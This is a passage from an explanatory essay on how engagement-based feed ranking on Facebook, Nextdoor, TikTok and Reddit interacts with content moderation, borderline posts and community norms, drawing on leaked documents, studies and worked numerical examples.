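Facebook's researchers also warned in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep" reshares, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He wrote that harmful posts could spread through these reshares before the company had time to catch them.

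One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", specifically favoured long chains of reshares. It raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next. Suppose Ben has no interest in arguing about a political post, but his friends would argue about it if he shared it. The downstream term would still push the post up Ben's feed because of his friends' predicted comments.

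Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health content (mainly politics and medical information) cut the spread of false material. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending it. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The memo gives Stepanov's account of what he said, written for people who needed to act on it. That makes it stronger evidence than an employee's guess about his motives, but it doesn't show how large a loss he would have accepted.

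A wider change mattered most in countries where Facebook's classifiers worked badly. The existing fix applied only to posts that software had identified as civic or health content, and the civic classifier missed many such posts in what the company called At-Risk Countries. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a test of three measures that did not depend on recognising what a post was about:

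- a speed limit, which slowed posts that were moving quickly from one resharer to the next
- a depth demotion, which reduced the distribution of posts at least two reshares away from the original
- the removal of downstream MSI for all content

The test was to run for a month in most of the top-tier At-Risk Countries, excluding the United States. It covered 4% of users, with 3% spread across the three test conditions and 1% in a control group. Researchers planned to compare inflammatory content, misinformation, what they called "essential content", MSI and the number of sessions. They hoped to learn which measure or combination would work best in a crisis. They also thought such measures would be easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

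The announcement contains no results because the test had not yet run. It cites "proven effects" from earlier work on all three measures. A colleague asked whether the evidence on depth came only from the United States and was told that depth demotions had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Neither claim comes with figures. The new test was meant to supply firmer evidence on this point.

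In 2020, Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept the weight of a comment high. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that this may have backfired, because divisive posts reliably get comments. This is plausible but untested. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) tracked ideological segregation and news quality in what users engaged with, and found that the changes were consistent with the 2018 update. The 2020 update is harder to reconcile with those changes, because it lowered weights instead of raising them.

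### Reading the leaked documents

Facebook disputed reporters' conclusions. According to Fortune (2021), the company called the leak a "curated selection out of millions of documents" and said it had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working on it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to a claim about society as a whole, but it doesn't address whether the change made the feed angrier.

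In written answers to the US Senate in April 2021, Facebook (2021) also stated that it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's memo is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of this statement. The memo concerns a different decision, whether to launch a safety measure that might reduce engagement, and by her account a material reduction would have been enough to stop the launch. However, Facebook did accept the change for civic and health content, so the documents don't support the claim that it always put engagement first.

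In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook integrity employee who worked on harmful content warned that most of the Facebook Papers are posts and comment threads from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook, where anyone could write about anything. Many of the people quoted had no part in the decisions they were discussing, and because the published copies hide their names and job titles, readers can't easily tell an expert from a casual commenter. The former employee still thought the material was worth reporting.

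This warning matters most for the internal "debates". The remark about demotions not working, for instance, shows that one employee was alarmed. The weights are better documented, since they come from notes that set out the formula or planned changes to it, and Facebook's spokeswoman confirmed to the Post that the angry weight was still zero in 2021. The findings on reshares and angry reactions fall in between. Data scientists with access to the company's records produced them, but the findings mostly reach the public as a sentence or two in a newspaper. Outsiders can now check some of the reporting against a searchable archive of more than 800 of the documents, which Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab opened in October 2023, according to The Journalist's Resource.

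### Ranking since then

The leaked weights are out of date. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Its vice-president for ranking, Lars Backstrom, said that for sensitive topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and the 7.9 billion reactions to them, and concluded that changes to the feed had substantially reduced the visibility of news. Reactions to sports, entertainment and retail pages did not fall in the same way. Facebook stopped limiting news and civic content in January 2025.

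Facebook still orders posts by personalised predictions, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, and a separate system ranks the comments under each post. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes how that system predicts whether a user will like a comment and whether the comment is spam, abuse or a breach of policy that should be demoted. The 2018 point scale did not distinguish between comments in this way. Meta does not publish the weights that would show how much an abusive comment helps the post above it, which is a separate matter from whether the comment is demoted within the thread.

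## What ranking does near the line between allowed and banned

Facebook enforced its rules by removing posts that broke them. The interaction weights it adopted in 2018 to rank posts did not measure whether a post broke the rules, but removal still affects ranking because it determines which posts are left to rank. If posts draw more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, a feed ranked by engagement will favour posts that only just comply.

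### Choosing among the posts that pass

A platform rarely knows for certain whether a post breaks a rule, so it trains classifiers to estimate the probability. Call this estimate p, and call the post's predicted engagement E. The feed then has a constrained optimisation problem to solve:

Maximise the total E of the posts shown, subject to p < t for each post

The platform chooses the threshold t. The solution is to discard every post with a p of t or more and rank the rest by E. The filter can run before scoring, as Facebook's does, or after it, as X's main policy check does. The result is much the same either way, as long as enough posts pass the filter.

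Real systems have more than one threshold. In a common arrangement described in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), the platform may immediately remove posts that a classifier marks as violations with very high confidence, and it sends possible violations to human reviewers. It demotes clickbait and other low-quality material that the rules allow. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) examines a Facebook classifier for violence and incitement that hid content above one score and deleted it above a higher one.

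Let x measure how close a permitted post is to the line, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (at the line). Suppose posts are spread evenly along this scale and engagement is E = 1 + 2x + u, where u covers all other influences and varies evenly between 0 and 2. Closeness to the line then affects engagement as much as everything else combined. The average x is 0.5 across all permitted posts, but 0.93 among the top 2% by engagement, where no post is below 0.8.

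This result can occur even if the engagement model has no information about the rule and the filter has none about engagement. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, described this kind of division of labour to the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished. "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number," he said. His team relied on the safety teams to remove harmful posts.

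Classifiers also make mistakes, and ranking makes some of them worse. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 posts break the rules, and violations the filter misses get three times as many views as other posts. The table compares two invented filters.

| | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 900 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Permitted posts removed by mistake | 990 of 99,000 | 198 of 99,000 |
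| Violations as a share of remaining posts | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Violations as a share of views | 0.31% | 0.90% |

With either filter, violations' share of views is about three times their share of posts. But more than half of the posts the stricter filter removes are permitted, because permitted posts vastly outnumber violations. A platform that tightens its filter to keep violations out of the feed therefore has to remove more posts by people who broke no rules.

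### The borderline-content curve

The claim that engagement rises towards the line is best known from a note that Mark Zuckerberg published on 15 November 2018, which is included in correspondence released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Zuckerberg wrote that, according to Facebook's research, people engage more on average with content as it approaches the line, "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", even when they tell the company afterwards that they don't like it.

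He reported this pattern in almost every category of content. Photos that stopped just short of nudity got more engagement, as did offensive posts that fell outside Facebook's definition of hate speech. He thought the pattern might also apply to the groups people join and the pages they follow. He didn't think the problem was new, and pointed to cable news and a century of tabloids.

Zuckerberg's phrase "no matter where we draw the lines" could mean two things. People may simply react more to sensational material, so engagement rises with sensationalism wherever the line is. A stricter line would then make the most engaging permitted posts milder, although they would still cluster near it. Or the line itself may attract attention, because people enjoy or resent posts that seem to test a rule. The peak in engagement would then move with the line and stay just as high. In both cases, as Zuckerberg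 argued, a stricter line would leave the incentive to approach it in place, but his note gives no evidence of how much a stricter line would achieve.

Facebook did not publish the underlying data. In the note, Zuckerberg gave no figures for the curve and did not specify which kinds of engagement it covers, how researchers measured a post's distance from the line, or whether they counted engagement per view or in total. An engagement-ranked feed shows engaging posts to more people, so totals would exaggerate any difference in how readers respond. Distance from the line must also have been hard to judge, since Zuckerberg wrote that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content.

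Internal documents that Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, later gave to the BBC offer some support. According to the documents, posts that touch on moral beliefs or incite violence are more likely to draw engagement, especially when the posts cause outrage. One study added that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". This is evidence that provocative posts get more reactions, but it doesn't show that reactions keep rising right up to the policy line.

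Zuckerberg's remedy was to train classifiers to recognise borderline content and to reduce its distribution more the closer it came to the line. He expected this to remove authors' reason for writing posts that stay just inside the rules. He prioritised clickbait and misinformation. He planned to make the reduction the default but let people switch it off, on the grounds that the content didn't violate any standard.

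### How strong a demotion has to be

A demotion that gets stronger towards the line doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of being close to it. This example uses the same scale for x, leaves out the other qualities, and sets engagement to 1 + 2x. The table shows the ranking score after a mild demotion, which multiplies engagement by 1/(1 + x), and a strong one, which multiplies it by 1/(1 + 3x).

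| Closeness to the line (x) | No demotion | Mild demotion | Strong demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The mild demotion halves the score of a post at the line, but that post still ranks above every post further away. The strong demotion reverses the order. In general, if engagement is 1 + bx and the multiplier is 1/(1 + ax), the score falls as posts get closer to the line only when a is greater than b.

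A platform therefore has to know how steeply engagement rises, and the slope may differ between categories such as suggestive photos and medical rumours. If b is 4 in some category, a post at the line scores 1.25 under the strong demotion, so moving closer to the line still raises a post's score. Classifier errors have a similar effect. If the classifier's estimate is only half of a post's true x, a post at the line scores 1.2 under the strong demotion instead of 0.75. Posts that people find provocative but the classifier rates as harmless would score highest.

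Cutting scores by a fixed proportion also turns the demotion threshold into a second line, with the same incentive to post just below it. If the platform halves the score of every post with an x above 0.8, a post just below that point scores 2.6 and a post just above it scores 1.3, so the best position is now just under 0.8. Facebook's usual penalty in 2019, which halved a bad post's score, had the same weakness.

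Demotion can also reduce the platform's engagement. In the table, a feed that shows only the top post would record an engagement of 3 without demotion and 1 with strong demotion. A platform may still have reason to demote. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, cites economic research in which platforms bear part of the harm from low-accuracy content, through advertisers, regulation and lost trust, so their best policy is usually to give up some engagement. How much they give up depends on how much of their activity comes from posts of this kind.

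### Hiding offensive posts on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a network where people use their real names and talk to their neighbours, has tested what happens when a platform hides offensive posts. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials with 100,000 users each.

In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid a comment from the treatment group only if a member had reported it and a model predicted that moderators would remove it. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, probably because members had seen many of them before anyone reported them. For the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Google's Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. The tool scored posts and comments almost as soon as people published them, and Nextdoor hid anything rated 0.7 or more from the treatment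 group's newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

Neither trial detected a change in how often people visited, how much they read or how much they wrote. The only other effect was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments people viewed in the second trial. Grüning and Katsaros conclude that platforms can hide offensive content at little risk to engagement.

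That conclusion is safest for platforms like Nextdoor. In the second trial, only about one in 1,750 post views in the control group was of an offensive post, so the filter had very little to remove. A platform where provocative posts fill much of the feed might lose more. The 95% figure also relies on the filter's own classifier to identify offensive posts, so it doesn't show how many objectionable posts the classifier missed.

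The trials provide little evidence on whether demotion discourages authors, as Zuckerberg hoped it would. Members of the treatment group saw fewer offensive posts, but their own posts lost no more of their audience than the control group's did. The Facebook study of violence and incitement is more relevant because the platform acted on the author's own comments. According to Grüning and Katsaros, deleting a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely in future, while hiding a comment had no significant effect. Authors may have to know about a penalty before it can change what they write.

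### Meta's 2025 change to its filters

In January 2025 Meta moved some of its enforcement back towards user reports. Hendrix (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, transcribes the video in which Zuckerberg explained the change. Meta's filters had scanned for any policy violation, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations. The company would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before taking a post down. Separately, Meta changed what it allowed by dropping restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender.

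Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. In the invented example above, moving from the stricter filter to the looser one spares 792 permitted posts and roughly triples the share of views that go to violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and reasonable people will disagree about that for insults and slurs. Better classifiers could make this trade-off less severe, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would use large language models for a second check on some content before acting on it.

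Another problem with relying on reports is that people have to see a post before they can report it. Zuckerberg made this point in the 2018 note, where he called proactive detection by AI the most important improvement in enforcing Facebook's policies. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that the company knows a post "will have done most of its harm" by the time someone has reported it and Meta has reviewed it. The 12% reduction in Nextdoor's first trial is consistent with his view, though Nextdoor's reporting system may be slower or less used than Meta's.

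Zuckerberg did not mention the demotion of borderline content in the video. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, from the newsletter psychoftech, argues that moderation can't handle hate speech or misinformation at this scale without unacceptable bias, error and controversy. It favours design changes, such as removing the incentive for comments and shares, which reduce risk without anyone having to judge what people may say. On this view, the effect of the 2025 change depends heavily on how the ranking treats the posts that the filters now let through.

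### Claims that Meta let borderline content back in

In March 2026 the BBC reported claims by more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, gathered for its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. One of them, a former Meta engineer whom the BBC calls Tim, had worked on a team that reduced borderline content, including misogyny and conspiracy theories. He said that as Meta fell behind TikTok, a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting legal but possibly harmful posts that users were engaging with. He said that managers "sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down" and that people were looking for another 2% or 3% of revenue in the next quarter.

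Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," it told the BBC. But Tim claims that the company lifted a limit, which doesn't require boosting any post. In the demotion example, removing the strong demotion raises the score of a post at the line from 0.75 to 3 without any bonus.

The evidence for the decision itself is thin. It comes from one anonymous engineer, and the BBC's report doesn't date the decision, cite a document that records it or estimate how much more borderline content people saw. If the engineer is right, the people in charge chose to relax the constraint, which would be a different failure from a ranking system that favours whatever a constraint misses.

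Motyl's documents provide firmer evidence about Reels, the short-video product that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. One internal paper found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7%. Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement". However, the figures cover comments that broke the rules, not borderline videos, and a different mix of users might explain part of the difference.

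Ding said that at TikTok he began to notice more borderline posts as the company revised its algorithm almost every week. He said the posts appeared after users had been browsing for a while, but he gave no measurements. TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said it had invested in technology to keep people from seeing harmful content, according to Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers*.

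### A campaign that increased late-night use

The calculations above assume that predicted engagement stays fixed when the platform adjusts its filters and demotions. Real ranking models keep learning from users' responses, so an intervention can change the predictions too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case in which such a change seems to have defeated the intervention's purpose.

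The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, from 29 April to 6 May 2022. To discourage late-night use without restricting or demoting anything, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos that told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

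During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while the effect on total use faded after about six weeks. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and therefore rarely showed them celebrity videos, which left it with little data to correct the mistake. The reminders produced that data. The system then learned to choose more appealing videos, and people stayed up to watch them.

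The changes in the feed fit this explanation fairly well. Categories that the same users tended to see alongside celebrity content gained a larger share of recommendations, and the changes lasted after the bonus ended. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. People watched live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, as much as before. That counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

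The explanation is less certain than the randomised result. Luo and colleagues could not inspect the ranking model's updates, and they accept that the videos may have worked partly as advertising. They expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates are consistent with this but too imprecise to confirm it. The implied effect on people who received a reminder because of the bonus is also surprisingly large, a 93% increase in late-night use from a single video that was generally shorter than thirty seconds.

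Luo and colleagues leave open whether demoting harmful content could backfire in the same way. Their mechanism gives no strong reason to expect it, because demotion gives the system fewer responses to learn from. Lifting a demotion is more like their experiment. If a platform stopped demoting borderline posts for a few weeks, the engagement they drew would enter the training data, and the ranking might keep favouring similar posts after the demotion resumed.

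## What happens when a feed sends outsiders into a community

Filters and demotions like those on Facebook and Nextdoor apply one policy to a whole site. A community's own norms depend much more on members knowing them, and a feed can bring in readers who don't know them. r/NoSleep, a subreddit for original horror stories, expects commenters to treat the stories as true. Asking whether a story really happened breaks the rule, and so does telling the author it was a nice story.

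Suppose a feed shows a NoSleep story to people who have never visited the subreddit. Many enjoy it, and some post comments praising the author. If the feed's value model rewards replies, these comments will raise the story's score, and the feed will show it to more outsiders. But each compliment spoils the illusion that the story is true for regular readers, and a volunteer moderator has to remove it. A model that could tell friendly comments from hostile ones would still reward the praise, which would be welcome almost anywhere else.

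The platform gains engagement from a surge of outsiders, while unpaid moderators do the extra work. The best measurements of this work come from r/popular, a feed that shows everyone the most active posts from across Reddit in the same order.

### A crowd from the front page

For years r/popular was the first thing new users and logged-out visitors saw on Reddit. Researchers think its "hot" score combines a post's age, its votes, the rate at which it attracts comments, and some measures of the quality of the post and discussion. Unlike the feeds on X and Facebook, r/popular doesn't predict how each person will react.

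*Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,306 posts from 1,320 subreddits that reached Reddit's r/popular feed. On average, these posts had 45 times as many comments as other posts from the same communities, 42 times as many removed comments and 70 times as many newcomers. The table applies these multiples to a hypothetical ordinary post.

| | Ordinary post | Post on r/popular |
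|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 900 |
| Removed comments | 1 | 42 |
| Share of comments removed | 5% | 4.7% |
| Newcomers | 4 | 280 |
| Newcomers per 100 comments | 20 | 31 |

Moderators have far more work, even though they remove a slightly smaller share of comments. They must remove 42 comments instead of one, and if they find violations by reading the thread, they must read 900 comments. A volunteer team can't easily add enough moderators for a single day.

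Newcomers increased faster than comments or removals. If they break rules more often than members do, removals should have increased faster than comments, but the two increased by nearly the same multiple. Suppose each newcomer in the example writes one comment and is three times as likely as a member to write something moderators would remove. If the removal rate on the ordinary post is 5%, the r/popular post should have about 52 removals, ten more than a 42-fold increase implies.

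One possible explanation is that newcomers behave better than regulars fear. Another is that moderators miss more violations when a thread is this busy, in which case the removal rate would understate the violation rate. Posts that reach the front page may also have broad subjects that are easy to discuss without knowing the local rules. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

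The multiples also overstate the feed's effect, because a post gets onto r/popular by attracting votes and comments. The comment rate across the whole subreddit is a better guide to the disruption. It rose by a median of 85% at its peak. The effects lasted about 12 hours.

The effects of appearing on r/popular were shorter and milder in subreddits with stricter moderation and in those that had appeared there before. Experience may help moderators prepare, and strict enforcement may discourage visitors from joining in. But these are associations, and subreddits that often reach the front page may differ in other ways that make an influx of visitors easier to handle.

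### What keeps a post on r/popular

If rule-breaking comments also helped keep a post on the front page, the behaviour the community was trying to stop would help keep the crowd coming. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, looked for this effect by recording the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023. They randomly sampled 10,000 of the 134,661 posts they saw. The sampled posts came from 694 subreddits, appeared in about 1.5 million snapshots and spent an average of 6.1 hours in the top 100.

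The researchers classed a comment as "undesired" if a language model rated it toxic or if someone had removed it before an outside archive could copy it. They then estimated how each feature of a post related to the post's odds of keeping its place until the next snapshot.

| Difference between posts | Odds of staying in top 50 | Odds of staying in top 25 | Odds of staying in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
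| Twice as many comments | +91.5% | +105.4% | +84.1% |
| Twice as many votes in the last ten minutes | +161.1% | +125.1% | +74.5% |
| Twice the share of undesired comments | +2.6% | +5.3% | +16.8% |

These changes in odds apply to each two-minute interval, so they can add up. Suppose a post in the top 10 has a 95% chance of still being there at the next snapshot, or odds of 19 to 1. If that chance stays constant, the post has a 21% chance of lasting an hour. Raising the odds by 16.8% increases the hourly figure to 27%, and raising them by 84.1% increases it to 43%. The association with undesired comments is large enough to matter near the top of the feed, but the total number of comments matters far more.

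The researchers warned that the design was observational. They also found a slightly higher proportion of undesired comments on posts nearer the top, but said the direction of causation was unclear. A bad-tempered discussion might push a post up, or a high position might attract bad-tempered people. The model also leaves much unexplained. In it, when a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) is twice as high, its odds of staying in the top 10 are less than half as high. That makes little sense as an effect of votes and probably reflects something the researchers didn't measure.

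In the version published in 2026, Chan, Choi and colleagues also compared similar posts. They grouped snapshots by how likely each post was to receive a burst of comments, given its age, title, position and earlier activity, and compared outcomes within the groups. Posts with at least 24 comments in the previous ten minutes had 28% higher odds of being in the top 10 at the next snapshot than similar posts with 11 or fewer.

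The results for undesired comments were weaker. When they made up at least 31% of recent comments, the post had 13% higher odds of being in the top 10 than similar posts where the share was below 19%. Smaller increases had no clear effect, and even the larger one made no clear difference to the odds of being in the top 25 or top 50, or to whether a post moved up or down. The published abstract reports "no significant evidence" that a higher share of undesired comments helps posts last longer, which is slightly too strong given the top-10 result.

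In the matched comparison, posts that climbed at least five places then received about 10% more comments and about 11% more undesired comments, with no significant change in the undesired share. This fits the near-equal rises in comments and removals in the 2024 study. Matching can't rule out unrecorded causes, and the researchers don't claim to have proved causation.

One association suggests that bad discussions can perpetuate themselves even without the ranking's influence. Posts with twice the share of undesired comments received 84% more undesired comments and 14% fewer other comments in the following two minutes. Hostile comments may provoke more hostility and discourage other people from commenting, though a divisive subject could produce the same pattern.

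The audit gives little reason to think that r/popular favoured rule-breaking itself, but neither version of the audit found that a higher share of undesired comments pushed posts down, even though Reddit's ranking was supposed to take some account of quality. Undesired comments also add to a post's comment count, so one may help the post about as much as any other comment. On this evidence, the ranking bypasses community norms only in that it rewards activity whether or not the community wants it.

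The measure of undesired comments is also poorly suited to local norms. Researchers had trained the toxicity model on comments from r/AskReddit, so it would be unlikely to flag a compliment on r/NoSleep. The compliment would count as undesired only if a moderator or bot removed it before the archive copied it. The audit therefore measures abuse better than it measures the innocent mistakes that outsiders are especially likely to make.

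### Communities that took in millions of newcomers

Members of online communities feared newcomers before recommender systems existed. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups, regulars complained every September about new university students who didn't know the customs. In the early 1990s America Online gave its customers access to Usenet, and newcomers began arriving all year. Users called this the "Eternal September" and blamed it for ruining their communities.

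Reddit later created a natural experiment by occasionally adding communities to its list of default subreddits, to which it automatically subscribed every new user. r/NotTheOnion had 239,805 subscribers just before it joined the list in May 2014 and more than three million a year later. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits added in 2013 and 2014.

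The ten subreddits don't seem to have gone through an Eternal September. During a six-month transition, the average comment scored 0.35 points lower than in the year before, against a model baseline of about 4.9. In the following year, it scored 0.30 points higher than before the change. Complaints about low-quality posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, from a baseline of 1.2% of comments. The subreddits' mix of topics came no closer to that of Reddit as a whole. However, members concentrated their discussion on a smaller share of the posts.

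The temporary dip is good evidence of disruption, because similar subreddits that Reddit didn't add to the list had no comparable fall. The recovery is harder to interpret. Scores were also rising over time in the comparison communities, and a larger audience can raise a comment's score without liking it any better. Newcomers may also have outvoted the old members, a possibility Lin and colleagues accept because they didn't separate the two groups. Their measure of topics also wouldn't show whether people had become ruder or less careful about local customs.

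A simple formula that Lin and colleagues use to describe growth helps to explain why trouble might be temporary:

Active members next month = (1 − p) × active members this month + c

Suppose a subreddit has 10,000 active members, and each month 10% of members leave and 1,000 newcomers arrive. If a recommendation raises arrivals to 5,000 a month, newcomers make up 36% of active members in the first month, 17% in the sixth and 13% after a year. The community eventually settles at 50,000 members, with newcomers again making up 10%. In this model, the shock comes mainly from the change in the rate of arrival, and regulars have time to teach each group of newcomers, although moderators end up with five times as many members to look after.

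Readers who arrive from r/popular differ from new subscribers because most of them may never return. If nearly all of them leave within a day, the next crowd will also be mostly newcomers, however many crowds the subreddit has already had. Evidence that communities can absorb new subscribers therefore doesn't show that they can teach their norms to passing readers.

r/NoSleep was one of the ten subreddits in the analysis, and interviews with its members suggest how it coped. It had about 240,000 subscribers when Reddit added it to the default list on 7 May 2014, and twice as many less than a month later. For Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, the researchers interviewed 12 people, including moderators, writers and people who mostly just read the stories. One said that the subreddit had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse".

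Kiene and colleagues attribute this partly to the moderators. There were already a dozen when the surge began, and they recruited more. They used a private subreddit to agree on decisions and draft announcements, so that they enforced the rules consistently. Ordinary members helped by reporting comments that broke the illusion and voting them down until Reddit's interface hid them. This "burying" meant the moderators didn't have to catch every violation immediately.

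Software handled some of the rest. A tool called AutoModerator detected simple violations, the comment box showed a reminder of the rules, and a limit of one story every 24 hours restricted how much newcomers could post. All of this depended on people who knew r/NoSleep's norms, because a report button is of little use if most readers see nothing wrong with a compliment.

The community survived the surge, but the stricter enforcement meant to protect it also changed it. Moderators tightened a rule about believable stories and explicitly banned supernatural ones, such as those about demons and vampires. Some established members felt that they could have handled such material without a ban, and one writer said he now contributed less often. Another member found the comments pleasantly free of trolling but not "very organic".

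Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, so the sample may leave out many of the people the growth drove away. Lin and colleagues' sample of communities may be skewed in a similar way, because Reddit's administrators chose which subreddits to add and may have preferred well-run ones with broad appeal. The two studies show that a large influx need not destroy a community, but they are less informative about small, specialised subreddits with few moderators, which might have the most difficulty.

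### Suggestions to join

Some recommenders suggest communities to join as well as posts to read. A good suggestion can help both sides, since a small group needs new members and people may not know it exists. The effect on norms depends on whether the system matches people by willingness to follow the group's customs or only by interest in its subject. Someone who clicks on ghost stories may enjoy reading r/NoSleep but have no wish to follow its custom of pretending the stories are true.

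Press accounts of Facebook's internal research have said that the company's group recommendations were responsible for most of the people who joined extremist groups on the site. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed, and it would be hard to interpret even if the figure were exact. If recommendations also accounted for most of the people who joined gardening groups, the figure would show that recommendations were popular but not that they favoured extremism. It would also include people who would have found the same groups through a search or a friend. Measuring the effect would require withholding the recommendations from a random set of users and counting how many joined anyway.

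The harm would also be different if a feed sent people to an extremist group. The newcomers may fit the group's norms, and its moderators may welcome them. The conflict would be with the platform's policy and with people outside the group, so protecting the group's norms from outsiders would not help.

### How much a community can control

According to the audit by Chan and colleagues, r/popular draws its posts from "nearly all consenting communities", which implies that a subreddit can avoid the feed's crowds by opting out. Reddit also excludes some communities itself, particularly those with sexual or other "not safe for work" material.

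A subreddit that stays out of the feed to avoid a crowd of thousands in one thread also gives up the new members the feed could bring. Being able to opt in or out also doesn't let moderators choose which posts represent their community on the front page. Chan and colleagues say that moderators currently have little influence over ranking, and propose controls that would let them adjust or override it. Without such controls, moderators can act on the comments that arrive but have little say over how many people the feed sends.

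Reddit has been reducing the role of its shared front page, though not mainly to help moderators. In December 2025 Steve Huffman, its chief executive, said that r/popular "sucks" and would stop being the default for new users, according to IBTimes UK's *Thousands Of Redditors React As Reddit Boss Declares r/popular 'Sucks'* (2025). He argued that it amplified what the most active users liked and gave a false impression of a single Reddit culture. At about the same time, Reddit announced that it would limit each moderator to five large communities, as The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* reports. The limit spreads authority among more people, but some teams may lose experienced moderators.

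In April 2026 Reddit removed r/all, a less filtered feed of popular posts, from its apps and said it would soon remove it from its main desktop interface too. This left r/popular as the official option for seeing what is trending across the site, according to Clubic's *La refonte de Reddit va en décevoir beaucoup* (2026) ("Reddit's redesign will disappoint many"). TechRadar reports that a Reddit spokesperson has said future changes may affect r/popular too.

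Personalised recommendations can still send outsiders into communities. Engadget's *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations* describes a new main feed that helps users discover communities they haven't joined, and a separate "following" feed for the ones they have. The app opens on the recommendations at first, and after that on whichever feed the user last viewed. Better matching might bring in people who care more about a subreddit's subject and are more willing to learn its rules. It could also spread newcomers over many threads, which might be easier to manage than one large discussion.

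A stream of visitors from personalised feeds would be harder for moderators to notice and for outside researchers to study. Anyone can check whether a post from their subreddit has reached r/popular, and researchers could audit that feed by copying one list every two minutes. To audit personalised feeds, they would need volunteers to share what they see or simulated accounts that imitate many kinds of user.

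## How authors and members adjust to what the feed rewards

Authors and established members notice which posts do well, and many adjust what they write. This creates a second feedback loop alongside the one in which a ranking model learns from users' reactions. When a change in ranking gives some kinds of post more reach, authors write more of them, so there are more of them for the feed to show. Members then see these posts more often, come to regard them as normal and start writing in the same way.

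The feedback loop between what a feed rewards and what authors write can continue without further changes to the algorithm. Suppose a feed favours posts that draw replies, and a tenth of the posts in a group are attacks on other members. If authors see that attacks reach more people and write more of them, the same algorithm will be choosing from a more hostile set of posts a month later.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

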